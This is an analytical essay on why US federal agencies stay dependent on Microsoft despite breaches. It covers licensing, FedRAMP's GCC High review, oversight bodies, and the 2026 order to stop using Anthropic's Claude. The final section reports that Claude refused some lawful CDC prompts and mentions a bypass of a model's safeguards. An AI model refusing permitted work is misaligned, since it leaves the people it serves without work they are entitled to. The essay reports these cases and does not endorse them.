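Critics have long argued that Microsoft makes its products harder to separate than they need to be. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, pointed out that Apple and Mozilla had built web browsers without tying them so tightly to the operating system. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, took a similar view in October 2026, provisionally finding that Microsoft's strength in business software comes from the barriers customers face when switching. The Legal 500's *The CMA Turns To Enterprise Software* (2026) lists built-in links between products,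 bundling and discounts on large agreements among the regulator's evidence.

Microsoft disagreed and said its products were "open and interoperable", according to The Indian Express's *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip*. The CMA has until February 2027 to make a final decision. Its findings concern British customers, including public bodies, but US agencies buy many of the same products.

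Few companies sell as wide a range as Microsoft. The CMA found that it had a strong position in all five kinds of software it examined: operating systems for PCs and for servers, office suites, security software and databases. An agency that left Microsoft entirely would probably have to buy replacements from several companies and make the products work together. Agencies have little more choice in cloud services. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services each held about a third of the British market in 2024, and Google, the next largest, held 5 to 10 percent, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Must Face Tougher UK Antitrust Probe, CMA Says*.

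Replacing only the security tools would be much cheaper than leaving the vendor altogether. But if those tools come in a bundle with email and office software, the agency pays for them whether it uses them or not.

An agency also needs the vendor's help right after a breach. Only Microsoft could cancel the key that Storm-0558 had stolen, and customers relied on SolarWinds and CrowdStrike for corrected software. A large migration can take years, so even an agency determined to leave has to trust the old vendor's repair in the meantime.

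Sometimes the vendor sells part of the remedy. In August 2021 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to keep better logs, citing the SolarWinds attack. Grotto recounts that Microsoft offered them discounted logging tools the following February. He quotes John Pescatore of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who compared Microsoft's security efforts to Tesla hunting car thieves because its own door locks didn't work. Agencies deserve some of the blame too. Grotto found it "baffling" that the government lacked adequate logs.

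### Licences that penalise rival clouds

GAO interviewed officials at six agencies and examined 11 of their cloud projects. It picked the agencies at random from 15 with large software budgets, but six are too few to represent the whole government. Officials at five of the six agencies had encountered licences that restricted their use of software in the cloud or made it more expensive.

GAO found that three agencies already held licences for software on their own servers but had to buy them again to use it in the cloud. Two faced extra fees for running a vendor's software on another company's cloud. Three reported that a vendor had required or encouraged them to run its software on its own cloud. One had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its data when the contract ended. GAO does not name the vendors, so its findings don't show how much of this was due to Microsoft.

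Officials from all three Defense Department components that GAO reviewed for *DOD Software Licenses* (2023) described similar restrictions.

The evidence that these terms keep agencies from leaving is weaker. Officials at the five civilian agencies told GAO that they had met few such restrictions and that the effects weren't significant. Two agencies avoided restrictions by buying licences from other providers, and one negotiated contract terms that offset the cost of buying its licences again. Another kept a system on its own servers because moving it to the cloud would have meant paying twice. The officials hadn't measured these costs, so their view that the effects were minor is weak evidence, but GAO doesn't show that the costs were large either.

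The Office of Personnel Management, the sixth agency, reported no restrictions. It was moving its systems to a single cloud provider, which GAO warned could lock it in. An agency that doesn't use a rival cloud won't face the penalties for using one, so reporting no restrictions doesn't show that it is free to leave.

*Google's shadow campaigns* (Microsoft, 2024) argues that Google should pay to offer Microsoft's software on its cloud, even to customers who own a copy for their own servers. It compares this with a streaming service, which has to pay for a film even if a subscriber owns the DVD.

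The comparison explains why a cloud company should pay something, but not why a customer should pay more for choosing one cloud over another. The CMA objected to that price difference. In 2025 it concluded that Microsoft's licensing made Amazon and Google less able to compete, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA told to expedite action against AWS and Microsoft to rebalance UK*. But the customers it consulted generally saw no direct causal link between using Microsoft's software and choosing its cloud, according to ITPro's *CMA review reveals conflicting views on UK cloud competition*.

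### Microsoft's free upgrade

Microsoft's 2021 security offer shows how an agency's switching costs can grow. ProPublica interviewed eight former employees who worked on the offer, most of whom spoke anonymously.

Many federal employees then used Microsoft's G3 licence. Microsoft's sales staff had spent years trying to move agencies to the G5, which has more security tools and costs nearly 60 percent more at retail. Agencies resisted, partly because other vendors already supplied some of the same tools. After the SolarWinds attack, Microsoft offered agencies a free year of Advanced Audit, a tool for investigating intrusions, but fewer accepted than the company had hoped.

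Around May 2021, Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser, asked Microsoft for an initiative to announce at a White House summit that August. The administration wanted agencies' existing licences to include the advanced security tools. Microsoft would not give the tools away permanently. Instead, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, pledged $150 million in technical services, and the company gave agencies the G5's security features free for up to a year.

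The services were as important as the software, because agencies often leave free software unused to avoid the work of installing it. Microsoft sent consultants to set up the tools and train staff, in effect paying the costs that would normally have discouraged agencies from switching. An agency that later wanted to remove the tools would have to pay such costs itself or find a competitor rich enough to pay them.

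Former sales staff said this was deliberate, and one called paid renewals "the end game". Wes Anderson, a Microsoft vice president, asked his teams to forecast which customers would start paying when the free period ended. Microsoft replied that businesses everywhere make forecasts.

The sales staff also urged agencies to drop competitors' security products, arguing that it was wasteful to pay for both. The former staff said every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for the G5 when it renewed in 2022 or 2023. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson, said many civilian agencies upgraded too, and that such an upgrade could displace half a dozen vendors or more. Executives at the security companies Trellix and Proofpoint said their companies had lost federal business as a result.

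Faehl cited the administration's urgent request. He also said that agencies were free to use other vendors, that Microsoft had no guarantee they would pay for the tools later, and that customers had kept the tools because they worked well. The Defense Department said it had tested several vendors' products and considered the upgrade crucial to its security, but it would not name the vendors.

Some procurement law specialists thought agencies should have refused Microsoft's free software. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that accepting it might break the ban on gifts from contractors, though he knew of no earlier case that applied the ban this way. Microsoft said it had treated the software as a 100 percent discount on existing contracts and had signed the written agreements required for free services.

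Microsoft's account of its antitrust precautions was less convincing. It told ProPublica that the White House had reviewed the offer and made sure "everything was proper". Tim Wu, the presidential adviser who had discussed the offer with Brad Smith by phone, denied approving anything. Microsoft then withdrew the claim and described the call as informal.

The former employees give strong evidence of how the offer worked but weaker evidence of why agencies renewed. Sondhi now works for Trellix, a Microsoft competitor, and agencies could also have renewed because they were satisfied. The offer also gave them better protection when they badly needed it. Still, each agency could have asked before accepting what it would cost to remove the tools a year later. The same question applies to the discounted AI tools that agencies have since adopted.

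### Who pays for the figures and the campaigns

Much of the public argument about federal dependence on Microsoft relies on Omdia's estimate that the company has 85 percent of the office software market. Banting and Short (2021) produced the estimate in *Monoculture and Market Share* for Google and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group.

The 85 percent covers federal, state and local government together, though Grotto and others quote it as a federal figure. The study gives Microsoft the same share of the worldwide market. Banting and Short don't explain how they estimated the government share, and they planned further research to check their assumptions. CCIA's *New Study Shows Microsoft Holds 85% Market Share in U.S. Public Sector* (2021) puts Microsoft's share at more than seven times its nearest competitor's. That comparison appears to come from the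 worldwide figures, which give Google 12 percent.

*America Needs To Renegotiate Its Most Famous Software Marriage*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Daily Wire, repeats the 85 percent figure for Microsoft's federal share without mentioning who paid for the study. It also says that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers switch providers each year, and blames Microsoft's licences. The switching figure probably comes from the CMA's investigation of the British cloud market, which the law firm Mills & Reeve summarises. The CMA blamed technical barriers as well as commercial ones, so the figure can't show how many US agencies would switch under different licences.

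Microsoft's share of the federal market may still be very high. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that more than 80 percent of federal workers used Microsoft's business software, although a worker can use a competitor's products as well.

Microsoft's competitors also fund campaigns about licensing. Ryan Triplette, who attacked Microsoft's licences in CyberScoop, runs the Coalition for Fair Software Licensing, which does not publicly identify its members. Bloomberg cited two people familiar with the group as saying that Amazon is a major funder, in an article The Colorado Springs Gazette reprinted as *Amazon after Microsoft’s cloud computing ambitions*. Microsoft says it understands that Google is a main funder too.

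Amazon and Google would both gain if Microsoft's software cost less to run on their clouds. Amazon told Bloomberg that it worked with trade associations for its customers' benefit, and Bloomberg noted that Microsoft also funds lobbying groups. These interests are a reason to check the groups' claims rather than dismiss them. GAO and the CMA, which have no competing product to sell, both found restrictive licensing of the kind the coalition complains about.

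### When leaving pays

A simple calculation can test whether it was rational to stay. It compares the cost of moving with the losses an agency could expect to avoid. Leaving pays if:

T × [(p1 − p2) × L − d] > S + M

T is the number of years the agency considers. The yearly chance of a serious breach is p1 with the old vendor and p2 with the new one, and L is the loss from such a breach. The new product costs d more each year. S is the cost of migration, and M is the expected cost of errors during the move.

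Suppose switching vendors would cut an agency's yearly chance of a serious breach from 10 percent to 5 percent, and a breach would cost it $100 million. Switching would then save an average of $5 million a year, or $25 million over the five years the agency considers. The new product costs the same as the old one, but migration would cost $30 million, and the agency expects errors to cost another $5 million. The agency stays because the $35 million cost of switching exceeds the savings.

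A breach at one agency can also harm others. Attackers who read one department's email learn what other departments have written to it and may find passwords that work elsewhere. If the loss to the whole government is $200 million, the expected saving rises to $50 million, which exceeds the cost of leaving. Staying could therefore make sense for the agency's own budget even when leaving would be better for the government as a whole.

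All the figures below are illustrative too.

| Assumptions that differ from the first example | Expected saving | Cost of moving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25 million | $35 million | Stay |
| A breach costs $200 million | $50 million | $35 million | Leave |
| A breach costs $200 million, but the new vendor's yearly risk is 8 percent | $20 million | $35 million | Stay |
| A breach costs $200 million, but the new product costs $4 million more a year | $30 million | $35 million | Stay |
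| A breach costs $200 million, but the agency looks only two years ahead | $20 million | $35 million | Stay |
| Migration costs $15 million | $25 million | $20 million | Leave |

The answer depends heavily on p2, which is the number an agency is least likely to know. The old vendor's failure is public, but the new vendor may have weaknesses that nobody has found. According to Grotto, SolarWinds' chief executive told investors that most customers he had spoken to thought the attack could have happened to any vendor. He had an obvious interest in that view, but if those customers were right, an agency had little to gain from leaving, even if switching was cheap.

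The defence is also reasonable for CrowdStrike, because competing security products commonly use kernel drivers too. The defence is harder to judge for Microsoft. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that other cloud providers had better protection against forged logins, so p2 may well have been lower than p1. But Microsoft's products are also the hardest of the three to replace, and the board did not estimate how much safer an agency would have been with another provider.

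Staying may therefore have been rational for many agencies, but they may not have done the calculation. GAO found that none of the five agencies that had encountered restrictive licences had analysed the effects of all of them, and none had formally made anyone responsible for doing so. GAO was studying licences rather than decisions made after a breach, but an agency that doesn't know what its licence restrictions cost would struggle to estimate S.

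The calculation also takes today's switching costs as given, although past purchases helped create them. An agency that accepted Microsoft's free upgrade and removed its other security tools raised its own switching costs. It may be right to decide a few years later that leaving is too expensive, but that doesn't justify the earlier choice.

### Reforming a vendor from within

Staying is easier to defend if customers can make the vendor improve. A fix by Microsoft protects all its customers without requiring any of them to migrate. The federal government is one of Microsoft's largest customers, so it has more influence than most. An agency that leaves gives up some of that influence, and its new vendor may not have made the same improvements yet.

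Outside pressure has changed Microsoft's behaviour before. The CMA considered regulating Microsoft and Amazon more strictly in the British cloud market, but decided to negotiate with them first. By October 2026 both companies had scrapped the fees they charged customers for moving data to another provider. They had also started connecting their data centres with competitors', beginning with Google's. The CMA kept the option of a full investigation, which gave the companies a reason to keep cooperating.

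An agency that always renews can't make that threat. Grotto argues that when customers can't easily leave, a vendor can make them bear more of the risk and has an incentive to leave strong security out of the basic product and charge extra for it. He points out that in roughly the year after the attack became public, SolarWinds' share price fell by more than 40 percent while Microsoft's rose by well over 40 percent. Share prices depend on much else, so this is only weak evidence that customers' freedom to leave disciplines a vendor.

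If a few large departments could credibly threaten to leave, the vendor might spend more on security and reduce the risk for everyone. Other customers would then benefit from a threat that only those departments had paid to make credible. The worked example leaves out this possible reduction in risk because it treats p1 as fixed.

Geer and colleagues' main objection applies even to a vendor that is trying hard. They argued that when nearly all computers run the same software, an attack that works on one will work on nearly all of them. They called this a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop that one disease can destroy. Their examples were Nimda and Slammer, two worms (programs that copy themselves from one computer to another). Both spread quickly because the next computer was likely to have the same flaws as the last.

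Spare equipment protects against random faults, but a spare computer with the same flaw is vulnerable to the same attack. Geer and colleagues therefore proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

CCIA, which published their report, had an interest in its conclusions because its members included Microsoft's competitors, according to Route Fifty's *Microsoft and cotton* (2003). CCIA said the conclusions were reached independently. The security company @Stake, where Geer was chief technology officer, said it had not approved the report and announced his departure. Some of the report's claims were also weak. Its assumption that Microsoft's operating systems would have 15 to 35 times as many flaws as others was based on the amount of code, not a count of flaws. But the argument for variety doesn't depend on that estimate,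 because even a well-made product will have some flaws.

The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, but it fits the argument closely because the computers that crashed all ran the same program. In the Storm-0558 attack, which did not spread from computer to computer, one stolen key could open mailboxes at many organisations because they shared Microsoft's email service. A limit on operating systems would not have prevented that, but if half the departments had used another company's email, the key would not have opened their mailboxes.

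Using more than one vendor has a security drawback as well as the cost of extra expertise. If the government runs two email systems, a spy who would accept secrets from any department can look for flaws in both. Using two systems limits how much one flaw can expose, but it doesn't necessarily make a breach less likely. The limit Geer and colleagues proposed would apply to the government as a whole, so no department would have to run two systems itself. Some departments would still have to switch vendors, and each would have good reason to wait for another to switch first.

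## Why did federal oversight not force a change?

Each department was inclined to wait for the others, so pressure on Microsoft had to come from officials who act for the whole government. FedRAMP could refuse to approve Microsoft's cloud services, the Cyber Safety Review Board could investigate the company, procurement officials could debar it, and the Justice Department could sue it for fraud.

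FedRAMP came closest to stopping a Microsoft product. Starting in 2020, its reviewers asked how GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for government, protected data as it moved between servers. They never got a full answer, but FedRAMP approved the service in December 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. ProPublica revealed the reviewers' doubts in March 2026, drawing on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

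### How GCC High spread during its review

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for highly sensitive government information. FedRAMP was supposed to let one security review of such a product serve every agency. FedRAMP's small staff couldn't keep up with demand, so many agencies reviewed products themselves against its standards and sent it the results for a final check. Agencies could use the products while they waited for that check.

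The Justice Department took this route. After an outside firm assessed GCC High and the department did its own evaluation, Melinda Rogers, its deputy chief information officer, approved the service in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. FedRAMP's public marketplace then listed GCC High as "in process", which in effect advertised it to other agencies for free.

The application reached FedRAMP that April. Its reviewers should have had little left to do, but GAO found around that time that some agencies' reviews were poor. FedRAMP had approved many applications that were missing details, and had begun to check new ones more carefully.

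The reviewers asked Microsoft for data flow diagrams, which show each step that data takes and where the system encrypts it. FedRAMP requires encryption in transit so that anyone who intercepts the data can't read it. Microsoft said that drawing diagrams for every service was too difficult, so the reviewers asked it to start with Exchange Online. Months later, Microsoft sent a paper that described its encryption strategy but didn't show where along the route the data was encrypted and decrypted, and the reviewers never moved on to other services.

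FedRAMP had given Microsoft a template for the drawings, and its reviewers said Amazon and Google routinely supplied this level of detail. But John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, blamed the lack of a standard and called the requests a "rock fetching exercise". The age of Microsoft's software is a more convincing explanation than Bergin's. Microsoft had built its cloud services partly on decades-old code, and two people who had worked on such services said the company's own engineers had struggled to map them. Microsoft replied that it ran one of the broadest platforms in the world and was continuously separating and strengthening its systems.

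Without the diagrams, FedRAMP couldn't check whether any data travelled unprotected. Their absence doesn't prove that any did, but the reviewers had a specific reason to worry. One told Justice officials that the team had found a problem each time it managed to see inside part of the system.

In summer 2023, after Storm-0558 had read email in the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, the White House's chief information security officer called Brian Conrad, the interim director of FedRAMP, which had approved that version. Conrad came away believing that the White House would back him if he stood firm. In October he ended the GCC High review, after his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 detailed technical sessions. He told Microsoft that it would have to start again if it still wanted approval.

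### Why FedRAMP could no longer refuse cheaply

Microsoft asked its customer, the Justice Department, for help. A Justice official told ProPublica that Bergin urged the department to "throw around our weight". Microsoft and the department met FedRAMP that December. Two people who attended said that Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sat beside Bergin and criticised FedRAMP's work. Microsoft said she still considers FedRAMP's approach misguided and stands by her department's evaluation.

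Rogers had practical reasons to want FedRAMP to approve GCC High. Her department couldn't easily remove the service, and it considered the cloud an improvement on the old government-run data centres. If FedRAMP refused and a serious hack followed, she would be the official who had accepted the risk. Officials at any other agency that adopted the service would have faced the same problem.

Other agencies had taken Justice's approval as a sign that GCC High met federal standards, and by summer 2024 several agencies were using it. Defence contractors such as Boeing had bought it too. The Pentagon required their cloud products to meet FedRAMP's standards, and Microsoft marketed GCC High as doing so, although FedRAMP had not approved it. Some contractors began to worry that they were breaking the rules and could lose their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the delay.

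FedRAMP's new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review that summer with a different team. The team set the diagrams aside and asked for other evidence, but got through only Exchange Online and Teams. It found problems with how Microsoft looked for flaws and how promptly it fixed them, and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him. Microsoft said FedRAMP never gave it this feedback.

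The team nonetheless favoured approval. It wrote that refusing would affect several agencies already using GCC High, and that approving the service with conditions and continued oversight was a "better value". FedRAMP granted the authorization on 26 December 2024, with a cover report that listed the deficiencies and warned agencies of unknown risks.

If FedRAMP had refused the service in April 2020, it would mainly have disrupted one department. Each agency that adopted the service afterwards made a refusal more disruptive, while the reviewers still knew little about the service's security. Bergin complained that the delay was holding back sales, but Microsoft could keep selling. The company therefore had less reason to produce the diagrams than if agencies had waited for FedRAMP's decision before buying.

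FedRAMP deserves some of the blame, because it had three years to reject an incomplete application and didn't. It could have set a deadline, or asked agencies other than Justice to wait. Either step would have slowed the government's move to the cloud, which successive administrations wanted to speed up.

One of the unknown risks was that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain GCC High, although the Justice Department barred people who weren't US citizens from such work. Justice officials learned of this in 2025 from ProPublica's reporting. Microsoft acknowledged that its written security plan did not mention foreign engineers, but said it had told Justice officials about them before 2020.

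### Assessors whom the vendor pays

Vendors pay the firms that assess them, so a firm that reports too many problems may lose the client. FedRAMP knew this and encouraged assessors to tell it privately about concerns they wouldn't put in an official report.

Microsoft hired Coalfire to assess GCC High and later replaced the firm with Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that in 2020 both firms privately admitted they could hardly get the information they needed from Microsoft. The reviewer said both recommended the product anyway.

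Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and said Microsoft had submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions. The account of what the firms said in private therefore rests on one anonymous person, but FedRAMP did put Kratos on a corrective plan, under which the firm could have lost its accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

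GSA, which runs FedRAMP, said the system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet its expectations. It also said assessors should report problems formally so the vendor can fix them. GSA did not answer questions about the private warnings, which FedRAMP would not have needed if it had trusted the official reports.

Bergin thought FedRAMP was being unfair. He argued that because FedRAMP decided which firms could act as assessors, it should have accepted their conclusions or taken its complaints to them. He had a point, since an assessment is of little use if FedRAMP has to repeat it. But accepting Kratos's conclusions would have meant relying on a firm that Microsoft was paying. FedRAMP could avoid much of this conflict of interest by choosing each vendor's assessor itself and charging the vendor for the work.

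### A smaller FedRAMP

The Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency cut FedRAMP's staff and budget. By March 2026, FedRAMP had about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade, yet it was approving products at a record pace. AI companies are among those using its faster process, and Perplexity completed the full version in November (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*).

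GSA said FedRAMP now had stronger oversight than when GCC High arrived in 2020. In 2024 the White House said FedRAMP must be able to "analyze and validate" vendors' security claims, but GSA described a narrower job. It told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves.

GCC High would have had trouble passing even that test, because the reviewers' main complaint was that they didn't have enough information. Leaving the decision to agencies also works only if they can review a product thoroughly. ProPublica found that many lack the staff to do this, so they rely on the vendor's claims and the assessor it paid.

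### A board with no powers, and then no members

The Cyber Safety Review Board did not issue approvals that it could withhold. Its influence depended on publicity and on its access to senior officials, which CISA's *Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) Members* describes as a "direct path" to the homeland security secretary and the president. A writer in Lawfare who had worked on the board's original rules suggested giving its staff permanent duties modelled on those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. Between accidents, that agency's staff track whether anyone has carried out its recommendations.

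On 20 January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, to end what it called the "misuse of resources" in an internal memo, according to Defense One's *DHS guts cyber review board as Trump moves against ‘misuse of resources’* (2025). The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which attackers linked to China had broken into at least nine telecommunications companies. DHS told the dismissed members they could reapply, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*.

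Four Democratic senators asked DHS in late May to reinstate the board, MeriTalk reported. DHS does not appear to have named a successor. Experts had told Congress that the board needed clearer rules on how members were appointed and when they should step aside, but fixing those problems didn't require dismissing every member in the middle of an investigation.

The board had finished its Microsoft review nine months before the dismissals, which removed the people best placed to ask whether Microsoft had kept its promises.

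### Why officials did not debar Microsoft

*Pentagon Warns Microsoft* (Dudley, 2025) reported that in August 2025 the Defense Department sent Microsoft a "letter of concern" about its engineers in China and opened an investigation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the arrangement a breach of trust. The department still signed the $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft's products nine months later.

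Hegseth's description of the arrangement helps explain why he went no further than a letter. He said Microsoft had designed the arrangement "to comply with contracting rules" even though it exposed the department to unacceptable risk. It is hard to debar a company for a practice that follows the rules, even a dangerous one. An official could have disputed whether Microsoft had followed the rules, because the Pentagon barred foreigners from its most sensitive data and Microsoft had not told the department about the engineers. But Microsoft quickly ended the practice, which weakened any argument that the government still needed protection.

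The government's dependence on Microsoft is probably the larger reason. If an official had debarred the company, agencies across the executive branch would have needed exceptions to sign new contracts with it. Because most federal workers used its software, agencies could soon have granted more exceptions than they refused, and officials would have gone through a long legal process that changed little.

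The Justice Department had a separate power over contractors that lie about security. In 2021 it announced that it would pursue them under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who defraud it. In December 2025 it also announced the criminal indictment of a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's compliance with FedRAMP standards. She pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Accenture.

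ProPublica found no public sign of a similar case over GCC High. Prosecutors would have needed evidence that someone had knowingly misled the government, and an incomplete diagram does not prove that. They would also have been investigating a product that their own department had approved, used and lobbied for.

Two of the officials involved later joined Microsoft. Rogers did so in 2025, and Lisa Monaco, who had announced the fraud initiative as deputy attorney general, became the company's president of global affairs. Microsoft said that both hirings complied with ethics rules, that Rogers's hiring had no connection with GCC High, and that Monaco does not work on federal contracts. Officials who may want a job with a large vendor have a reason not to antagonise it, though the hirings alone don't show that either official favoured Microsoft while in government.

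### Security statements that became optional

After the SolarWinds attack, the Office of Management and Budget tried to set a minimum standard for all vendors. In September 2022 it told agencies to have each software producer state that it followed certain secure development practices, and in March 2024 the White House approved a common form for these statements, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Requirements*. The companies vouched for themselves, so the form could not show that their software was safe. But if a company had signed a false statement, the Justice Department might have had clearer evidence of deception than an incomplete diagram.

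On 23 January 2026 the budget office withdrew the requirement, calling the process "unproven and burdensome", according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026). Agencies may still ask for the form but no longer have to, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the government's purchasing rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

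The budget office argued that a single form had diverted agencies from setting requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. The complaint that the form was burdensome is less persuasive. In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Steve Lipner, who runs the industry group SAFECode, wrote that the group hadn't found the form especially burdensome. Its main concern was that the form covered only some of the practices NIST recommends. Agencies can now write stricter terms, but each has to negotiate them with Microsoft by itself.

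### Senator Wyden's requests

Senator Ron Wyden pressed harder than any other member of Congress for action against Microsoft, but a single senator can only make requests. Mitchell (2023), in *Sen. Wyden urges Cyber Safety Review Board, FTC and DOJ to investigate*, quotes him as saying that officials repeatedly "rebuffed" his requests for a board review of the SolarWinds attack. After Storm-0558 he appealed to three agencies at once, and TechRadar's *Microsoft slammed for negligent cybersecurity following Chinese hack* lists his request to each. In 2024 his staff also contacted Microsoft directly about Kerberoasting, a technique in which an intruder on one computer exploits the old RC4 encryption to crack administrators' passwords.

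| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| CISA and DHS, after 2020: have the board study the SolarWinds attack | They declined |
| CISA, July 2023: have the board study the Storm-0558 intrusion | The board did so and criticised Microsoft severely |
| Justice Department, July 2023: examine whether Microsoft's negligence broke federal law | No public case against Microsoft followed |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC), July 2023: examine whether Microsoft broke the laws it enforces, including those on deceptive practices | Wyden was still asking the FTC to act two years later |
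| Microsoft, July 2024: warn customers about Kerberoasting in plain English | Microsoft published a technical blog post that October and promised to disable RC4 |
| FTC, September 2025: investigate Microsoft for negligence | The FTC acknowledged the letter and declined to comment |

The report of the FTC's reply comes from a news aggregator, Particle.news (*Wyden Asks FTC to Probe Microsoft Over Ascension Ransomware, Citing Insecure Defaults*), and the FTC may have done more in private. Microsoft responded promptly but grudgingly on Kerberoasting. Wyden (2025) complained that the company had put its post on the problem on an obscure page on a Friday afternoon and still had not released the promised update eleven months later.

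Wyden compared Microsoft to "an arsonist selling firefighting services" because it charges customers extra for security. The comparison is partly unfair, because nobody has shown that Microsoft leaves its products insecure on purpose. But he was right that customers kept buying from Microsoft after attackers had broken in, so the company had less reason to act on his letters.

### Did milder oversight work?

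A defender of the government's approach could argue that it improved security without a ban. Under CISA's directives, agencies disconnected Orion and replaced stolen passwords within days or weeks. Microsoft stopped charging for important logs, moved its signing keys into secure hardware and tied part of its executives' pay to security. The government also avoided moving millions of employees to a new email system.

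Some evidence suggests that pressure made the difference. After the SolarWinds attack, Microsoft blamed federal agencies for not pushing it to defend against stolen keys, according to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden Requests Federal Agencies Investigate Lax Cybersecurity Practices by Microsoft*. This is Wyden's hostile summary of the company's position, but if it is accurate, Microsoft thought its customers could influence what it fixed. Its largest reforms came after Congress, the White House and the board had all started pushing.

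Formal oversight did not cause all of these changes. Microsoft announced the free logs in 2023, months before the board finished its review. It stopped using engineers in China because of a news story about the arrangement, which FedRAMP and the Justice Department had not noticed.

The defence also fits GCC High badly. Over more than three years, FedRAMP failed to obtain adequate diagrams for a single email service. Persuasion evidently worked better for free logs, which cost Microsoft some storage and lost sales, than for the diagrams, which would have required it to untangle decades of old code and might have exposed more faults.

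FedRAMP also had an option between approving GCC High and banning it. It could have tried to let the Justice Department keep using the product while discouraging other agencies from adopting it until Microsoft supplied the Exchange diagrams. In 2020 this would have disrupted very little government work and given Microsoft a commercial reason to finish the diagrams.

FedRAMP eventually compromised by approving the service on the condition that oversight continue. Microsoft says it has met the conditions. Checking that would take time from FedRAMP's remaining employees, who its director says are "entirely focused on" issuing new approvals.

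## What happened when the Pentagon ordered an AI model removed?

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, an American company whose main AI model is Claude. The order came from a dispute over Anthropic's limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude more freely than Anthropic would allow, and did not consider the model unsafe. Trump gave the department six months to comply, and on 5 October, 220 days after the order, the department said it had stopped.

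The government never ordered agencies to permanently stop using Orion, Microsoft's email or CrowdStrike's Falcon, so nobody knows how long that would have taken. The removal of Claude is the best available measure of how hard it is to stop using a frontier AI model.

### What each side wanted

In autumn 2025 the department and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to AI models. The department wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Both limits already applied to the department's use of Claude, and the court found that the department had not previously treated them as a security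 risk.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI had made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it couldn't accept Anthropic's limits on these uses. The safety concerns therefore came from the vendor and applied to only two uses of Claude.

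The department held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said other vendors had never raised such concerns. An Anthropic executive who was there testified, without contradiction, that Hegseth said nothing about the model being unsafe or insecure.

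Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second implies that it is essential.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary and chief technology officer, wrote the four-page memo that justified the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had a backdoor into Claude after the department installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

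Michael had a better argument about how Anthropic trains Claude. He told CNBC that the company's policy preferences were "baked into the model" and could affect work the military was entitled to do, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*. In 2025, Claude had already rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A model that refuses a lawful order at a bad moment is a real problem for an army, but it is not misaligned if the developer intended the refusals.

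Two appeals court judges raised a broader concern at a hearing in May. One of them, Gregory Katsas, said the model was "still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern is closer to a doubt about safety, but it applies equally to the models the department bought instead.

The government did act over a weakness in one of Anthropic's models in June, but it used export controls instead. According to Stan (2026), in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, Michael says that Anthropic refused to withdraw a model after the government learned that someone had bypassed its safeguards, and that the company was under export controls within two hours. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, write that the Commerce Department reportedly imposed the controls on 12 June and lifted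 them on 30 June.

### How deeply the department relied on Claude

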